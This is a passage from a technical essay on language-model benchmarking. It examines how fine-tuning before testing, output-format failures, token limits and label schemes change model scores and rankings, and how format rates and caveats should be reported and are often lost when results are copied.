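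The adjustment can also change the ranking of model families. Before it, Qwen 1.5, whose pre-training text included instruction data, scored higher than Llama 2 and Pythia at every level of compute, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing. Afterward, all three families followed similar curves.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the idea to 24 benchmarks and 61 models, both base and instruction-tuned. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, on up to 50,000 examples from its training set, and compared the model rankings from every pair of benchmarks. Fine-tuning raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks agreed on an average of 88% of model pairs instead of 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For NQ-Open, a test with short written answers,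 the average τ with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

Some of this improvement may come from the choice of baseline and benchmarks. The untuned models were given no solved examples, which probably hurt many base models more than a few-shot prompt would have. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks that showed anomalies during fine-tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. Only NQ-Open and GSM8K required written answers, and no model had more than 14 billion parameters.

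Closer agreement between benchmarks doesn't necessarily make the rankings more accurate. After fine-tuning, a single factor explained 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%. That would happen if fine-tuning removed misleading differences in how much practice the models had had, but also if one model was truly better at mathematics and another at trivia, and fine-tuning brought each up to the other's level.

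### Whether the tuning teaches the task

A model fine-tuned on 600,000 mathematics problems has probably learned some mathematics as well as how to present an answer. Strozzi gives three reasons a score can rise after fine-tuning: the model has learned the format, it reasons more reliably when it has to write in a structured way, or it has learned to use the skill in the training data. According to Strozzi, telling these apart requires also scoring the original model in a way that tolerates other formats.

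The gap that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues created and then removed doesn't settle this, because their training data could teach both form and content. The fill-in-the-blank results are better evidence. That format removes the newer models' lead on MMLU without any fine-tuning, so the lead can't have come mostly from knowledge. There is no such check for GSM8K, where the newer models' 19-point lead may include real arithmetic skill gained from mathematical text in pre-training. Equal training would hide that skill by teaching it to the older models too.

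As a control, Zhang and colleagues ranked the base models, before any fine-tuning, by their bits per byte on texts from Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and arXiv. The texts were all from 2025, too recent for any of the models to have seen in training. This ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average τ of 0.78. The order after fine-tuning therefore largely reflects differences that already existed between the base models.

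That control works only for base models, since τ was 0.51 for instruction-tuned ones. It also tests only the order of the models, not how much each one learned. A model that predicts ordinary text well may learn new tasks faster, in which case the control would succeed even if fine-tuning taught a lot of content.

The choice of training data can matter as much as the amount. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small Qwen model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by over 16% depending on the dataset. A tester could therefore favour a model, even accidentally, by choosing data that suits it.

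Their alternative needs only one example with a known answer. In the first stage, reinforcement learning on that example teaches the model the format. In the second, the model writes 32 answers to each test question, and the program rewards those that match the most common answer, without using the answer key. This method raised the correlation between model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics test, from 0.58 to 0.91. The table shows the resources the method used for a model with 0.6 billion parameters on GSM8K.

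| Method | Time | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 19 minutes | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning, then the test | About 2 hours | 6.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then the test | About 10 hours | 32 |

To check whether models were adapting to the specific test questions, Wang and Heckel trained on half of MATH-500 and tested on the other half. Scores on the two halves were nearly the same. This rules out substantial overfitting to individual questions, but the scores would also match if training had made the models better at mathematics in general.

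In published scores, models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B led it by 27 points on average. Wang and Heckel's main finding is that this lead almost disappeared once all the models had gone through the new procedure. They take this as a sign that many reported gains come from familiarity with the task. But the procedure trains the base model on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, and several of the fine-tuned models had already had such training. The base model may have caught up by making the same real gains. Models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 still kept a consistent lead after the procedure.

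The second stage can also teach a model something wrong. On a medical diagnosis test, Wang and Heckel skipped the first stage for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses, because the program rewarded only agreement among the model's own answers.

### Long inputs and code repair

None of these experiments covers either of Xiaomi's disputed tests. BOSE includes no code tests, and Luan and colleagues list code among the areas still to try. Zhang and colleagues used mainly multiple-choice questions. Wang and Heckel say their method doesn't suit code generation, because agreement between outputs is a poor guide to whether code is correct. They haven't tried it on agents.

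Training on long prompts would also cost much more than training on GSM8K questions. If the tester used short prompts to save money, the model might follow the format on those but stop following it at 64,000 tokens. At least some of the training examples would have to be about as long as the test prompts.

For code repair, the nearest precedent is SWE-Llama, whose patches applied more often after fine-tuning. But the model was trained on how to fix bugs as well as how to write a patch, so we can't separate the effects of the two.

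A tester could separate skill with the edit format from skill at fixing bugs by training the model only on the format. Each training prompt would contain a source file and an exact description of the change, such as "after `month = 1`, add a line that increases `year` by 1". The model would only have to write that change as a search/replace edit. It would get practice in copying lines and placing the markers, but little in finding or fixing bugs.

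After this practice, the tester would run every model on SWE-Bench again. If DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Base's edits then applied as often as V3.1-Base's and the model resolved about as many issues, format would explain the original gap. If its edits applied but it still resolved far fewer issues than V3.1-Base, a capability gap would be more likely, provided the tester had ruled out a serving error.

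## Judging and reporting a comparison when a model missed the format

There is a good case that a model should lose points for a format failure. Copying a pattern from the prompt is one of the most general skills a base model has. A model that reads three solved repairs and then writes its edit in another form has failed at that skill, on a prompt that other models handled. On this view, the low score is accurate, and correcting it for format hides a weakness. Hugging Face took a similar position when it kept the penalty for post-trained Qwen models. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) also counts failure to follow the format as a limitation of the model.

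The case is strongest when the examples lie far back in a long prompt, because SWE-Bench and needle tests partly measure how well a model uses distant text. If DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Base writes good edits after short prompts and malformed ones after long prompts, the malformed edits may come from a weakness that also affects its repairs.

Whether the penalty is fair depends on how the reader will use the score. A developer choosing a base model for post-training cares most about skills that are hard to add. A short answer format usually isn't one of them, since Erkan's models learned several in 80 training steps. Someone who will use the base model as it is needs correct answers in the right format. Suppose model P scores 42% under strict scoring and 44% under lenient scoring, while model Q scores 30% and 50%. The developer should prefer Q for its higher lenient score, but the other user should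 prefer P because it more often gives a correct answer in the required format.

Even for that other user, how much a format failure matters depends on the surrounding software, which can often detect a malformed output and retry. If 60% of a model's attempts are well formed and the attempts are independent, allowing up to three attempts produces a well-formed output 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6% of the time and takes 1.56 attempts on average. Retries help only if the output varies from one attempt to the next.

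*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 21.1% used structured formats such as JSON for at least some answers. It advises developers to test format skills separately and to allow retries, so that the score reflects the skill the benchmark claims to measure. By that standard, labeling a strict score "code repair" is misleading, because the score also depends on following the format.

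### Cases where form and content are hard to separate

A required output format can limit how much working a model writes down. Sinha and colleagues measured how long models could keep a running total. The prompt listed five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99, and included some solved examples. In each turn the model received one or more words and had to write only the new total, between a pair of answer tags. An output broke the format if it lacked the tags or had no valid integer between them.

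About a tenth of outputs broke the format. Qwen3-8B had a higher rate because it wrote sums such as "39 + 51 = 90" between the tags. Sinha and colleagues wanted to measure totals without written working, and they counted these outputs as errors. A scorer that takes the last number would read 90, but it would reward Qwen3-8B for using a method that the instructions ruled out, since each extra token gives a model another step of computation. When they let the Qwen3 models reason before answering, format errors became negligible.

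In the same experiments, Gemma 3 12B's format failure rate rose sharply to 100% for a different reason: its context window was full when each turn contained ten words.

A demanding format can also change the answers themselves. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) tested four post-trained models on five benchmarks, including 100 of the hardest problems from MATH. One prompt required step-by-step reasoning and a final number. The JSON prompt required separate fields for the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the answer. A prose prompt required the same content without JSON, to separate the effect of the format from the effect of longer instructions. The table gives scores on the MATH problems for three of the models.

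| Required output | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free reasoning | 89.3% | 88.7% | 62.3% |
| Detailed prose | 89.0% | 80.7% | 53.7% |
| JSON | 88.7% | 52.5% | 34.3% |
| JSON, limit raised from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens | – | 84.0% | 36% |

Sonnet and Haiku were almost level with free reasoning and 36 points apart with JSON. When the scorer couldn't parse the JSON, it took the last number in the text, so even a response cut off halfway could yield an "answer". Fan's report of no parse failures therefore misleadingly suggests a format rate of 100%. Haiku reached the token limit in 49% of its JSON responses, and 45 of those 49 responses were wrong. Raising the limit recovered 87% of Haiku's loss. Most of the gap between the two Claude models therefore came from an ordinary format failure caused by a length limit.

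GPT-4o-mini is a harder case because its score fell by 28 points even though none of its responses reached the limit. Lenient scoring can't recover these points because the answers were wrong. In a separate run, Fan asked the model to reason freely first and then convert the result to JSON, which recovered 87% of the loss. The model could evidently solve many of these problems when it didn't have to produce JSON at the same time.

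Fan attributes the loss to reasoning and formatting competing for the model's limited capacity. People whose software needs the reasoning inside JSON do incur this loss, but anyone who can ask for the answer in two steps can mostly avoid it. A small form may not lower the score. Haiku scored 90.3% with a single field for reasoning, so a marker such as `####` is unlikely to cause this kind of loss.

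The evidence that strong models avoid the penalty is weaker. Sonnet scored 93% with the full JSON form in Fan's original batch, but 60% and 63% when Fan later repeated the test. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how the provider served the model. But Sonnet's scores under the other conditions stayed stable, so the drop could also reflect a real sensitivity to the format. The large effects also appeared mainly in mathematics, and Fan tested no base models.

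Post-trained models can miss the required format even when it is a single character. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, Lim and Lim (2025) gave multiple-choice questions to 20 instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They labelled the same options with digits, letters or Roman numerals and told the models to respond with only the label. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the right label exactly. The table gives averages over the models.

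| Labels | Accuracy, MMLU | Accuracy, MMLU-Pro | Valid labels, MMLU-Pro | Valid labels with three examples, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 63.06% | 35.50% | 98.81% | 99.38% |
| Letters | 42.16% | 22.33% | 51.22% | 58.17% |
| Roman numerals | 32.62% | 20.17% | 44.12% | 56.14% |

Three solved examples did not improve results by a statistically significant amount. The smaller of two Phi-3 models scored 64.37% on MMLU with digits and 0.03% with letters, so a reader who saw only the second score would conclude that the model had none of the knowledge that MMLU tests.

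Many models wrote a digit when the options had letters. When Lim and Lim accepted digits too, the number of models with more than 80% usable labels rose from 7 to 13 with no examples and from 6 to 15 with three examples. If the right option is C, an answer of "3" identifies it clearly enough for a developer comparing what models know, but a program that expects a letter can't use it.

These results also weaken the idea that format-following is one general skill. On MMLU-Pro, the same Phi-3 model gave a valid label 97.11% of the time when the labels were digits and 0.01% when they were letters. A test with one format can't show how well a model follows formats in general.

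Some of the failures may be trivial, since the exact-match rule also rejects a correct letter followed by a full stop. All the models ran at reduced numerical precision, which may have hurt some more than others. Lim and Lim also compared five post-trained models with their base versions, with and without examples. Post-training raised average accuracy in nine of the ten comparisons but made scores more consistent across labels in only five.

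### What to do with a suspect score

A tester who suspects a format failure can work through these steps in order:

1. If the outputs or the weights are available, rescore the outputs or rerun the test. Rescoring isn't fair when the broken format gave the model extra room to compute, as with Qwen3-8B.
2. If neither is available but the format rate *f* is known, report the range from the strict score *S* to *S* + (1 − *f*).
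3. If the format rate is also unknown, flag the score and leave it out of averages and rankings.

For DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Base, a tester who can run the public weights starts at step 1, while a reader who has only Xiaomi's table is at step 3.

The range in step 2 is sometimes enough to rank two models. A model with a strict score of 40% ranks above one with a strict score of 30% and a format rate of 96%, because the second model's corrected score can't exceed 34%. If the second model's format rate were 80%, its corrected score could be as high as 50%, and the order would be unknown. When the scores are close, the ranking is certain only if the lower-scoring model has a very high format rate. MiMo-V2-Flash-Base led Kimi-K2-Base by 2.6 points on SWE-Bench, so format failures couldn't have decided the order if Kimi's format rate was above 97.4%.

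When a tester drops a score from an average, the same test has to go for every model. Xiaomi's table has nine code tests, and averaging them shows why:

| Tests included | DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 54.03 | 52.20 |
| Without SWE-Bench | 57.69 | 57.55 |

V3.2-Exp trails by 1.8 points when SWE-Bench is included and is practically equal to the other model when it is left out. If a tester dropped the score only for V3.2-Exp, that model would appear to lead by 3.5 points (57.55 against 54.03), only because SWE-Bench is harder than most of the other tests.

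Developers could also abuse the third step by blaming format for any test on which their own model did badly. To prevent this, they can set a rule for flagging scores before seeing them and apply it to every model. One reasonable rule is to flag a score whenever 1 − *f* is larger than the gap between the models' scores.

### Why an asterisk isn't enough

Xiaomi's asterisk is a warning to careful readers, but Xiaomi states no format rate or threshold, so readers can't calculate a range or assume that the unmarked scores are free of format failures.

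The mark is also easily lost when scores are republished. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench AgentLess Repair*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists all four of Xiaomi's scores but shows V3.2-Exp's 9.4 without the mark. Nothing on the page suggests a format problem, so the model looks less than half as good as V3.1.

Copied results can keep their asterisks but lose the differences in what they meant. *MiMo V2 Flash*, a copy of Xiaomi's project page, explains every asterisk with the same note, that the model "may fail to follow the prompt or format". Xiaomi's report gives a definite warning for SWE-Bench and a tentative one for the needle tests, but the copy makes both tentative.

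Details in a separate column can get lost too. Aider is a program for editing code with a language model, and its leaderboard lists the edit format used for each score. LLM Reference's *Code editing across 8 programming languages* (the test has six) repeats the top score of 88.0 but gives the harness as "Not recorded". Putting a range in the score cell would make the warning harder to lose than a symbol or an extra column would.

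### A more complete table row

The following row uses the invented model from the earlier example of a corrected score.

| Model | Strict score | Format rate | Lenient score | Solved examples | Stop string | Serving software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X, base | 30% (150 of 500) | 60% (300 of 500) | 42% ± 6 | 3 | `Problem:` | vLLM, exact version and date of run |

A note under the table should explain how the tester obtained the lenient score, in this case by reading 50 of the 200 malformed outputs. It should also give the output limit, because changing that limit alone moved Haiku's score from 52.5% to 84.0% in Fan's experiment. The prompts and raw outputs can go in a separate file.

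Some papers already measure format separately from content. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), a study of structured output from small models, records whether each output is valid, whether its answer is correct, and whether a task-specific checker accepts it.

The software column lets readers check for known serving errors, such as the faulty indexer in V3.2-Exp's code. In tests with agents, the column should also name the harness. On *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark based on Japanese financial certification exams, Kimi K2.6 scored between 43.9 and 74.7 depending on the harness.

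*RealSWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, lists the model identifier and reasoning setting for every model, and the provider for those it reached through an intermediary. This is more than most reports give, but some identifiers are more precise than others. The one for DeepSeek V4 Pro has no date, unlike the one for Claude Haiku 4.5, so someone who uses it later could get a different version. Fan's trouble repeating the Sonnet result shows why testers of hosted models should also record the date of each run.

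### What developers report now

*DeepSeek-V4* gives the metric and the number of solved examples in the prompt for each base-model test, but its table doesn't show how often outputs followed the format. It treats scores within 0.3 points of each other as equal. On GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, 0.3 points is about four answers, so a few unreadable outputs could decide which model comes out ahead.

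*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) presents its base-model scores in much the same way but adds a comparison in bits per byte on held-out text, which avoids format failures. The new base model did best on every task. DeepSeek mainly compared its own models, saying that such tests can't be run through other companies' APIs. But it could have run open-weight base models such as Kimi-K2-Base itself.

Aider's leaderboard comes closer to the row above. Its benchmark has 225 programming exercises, and a model that fails one gets a second attempt after seeing the test results. Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* defines the leaderboard's format figure as the share of problems where the model follows the specified edit format. The table shows three entries from Steel.dev's *Aider*, a June 2026 copy of the leaderboard that keeps this figure. The models are no longer current.

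| Model | Exercises solved | Well-formed edits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 88.0% | 91.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June preview, default setting | 79.1% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, reasoning mode | 74.2% | 97.3% |

A reader can use the format rate to rule out format failures as the full explanation for a gap in scores. DeepSeek's model failed 58 exercises but broke the format on only six, so format can explain at most 2.7 points of its 13.8-point deficit to GPT-5. GPT-5 failed 27 exercises and broke the format on 19, so its true lead may be larger than 13.8 points.

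The 97.3% also shows that post-training can teach V3.2-Exp an edit format, whatever caused the base model's failure in Xiaomi's test. But Aider's exercises are short, so the result doesn't show how well the model follows a format in a long prompt.

Aider doesn't give every model the same format. The Gemini model used a variant called diff-fenced and the other two used diff, so their format rates aren't strictly comparable. The leaderboard lists each model's format, but it has no lenient score, so readers can't tell how many malformed edits contained a correct solution. For GPT-5, finding out would mean reading the edits from 19 exercises.
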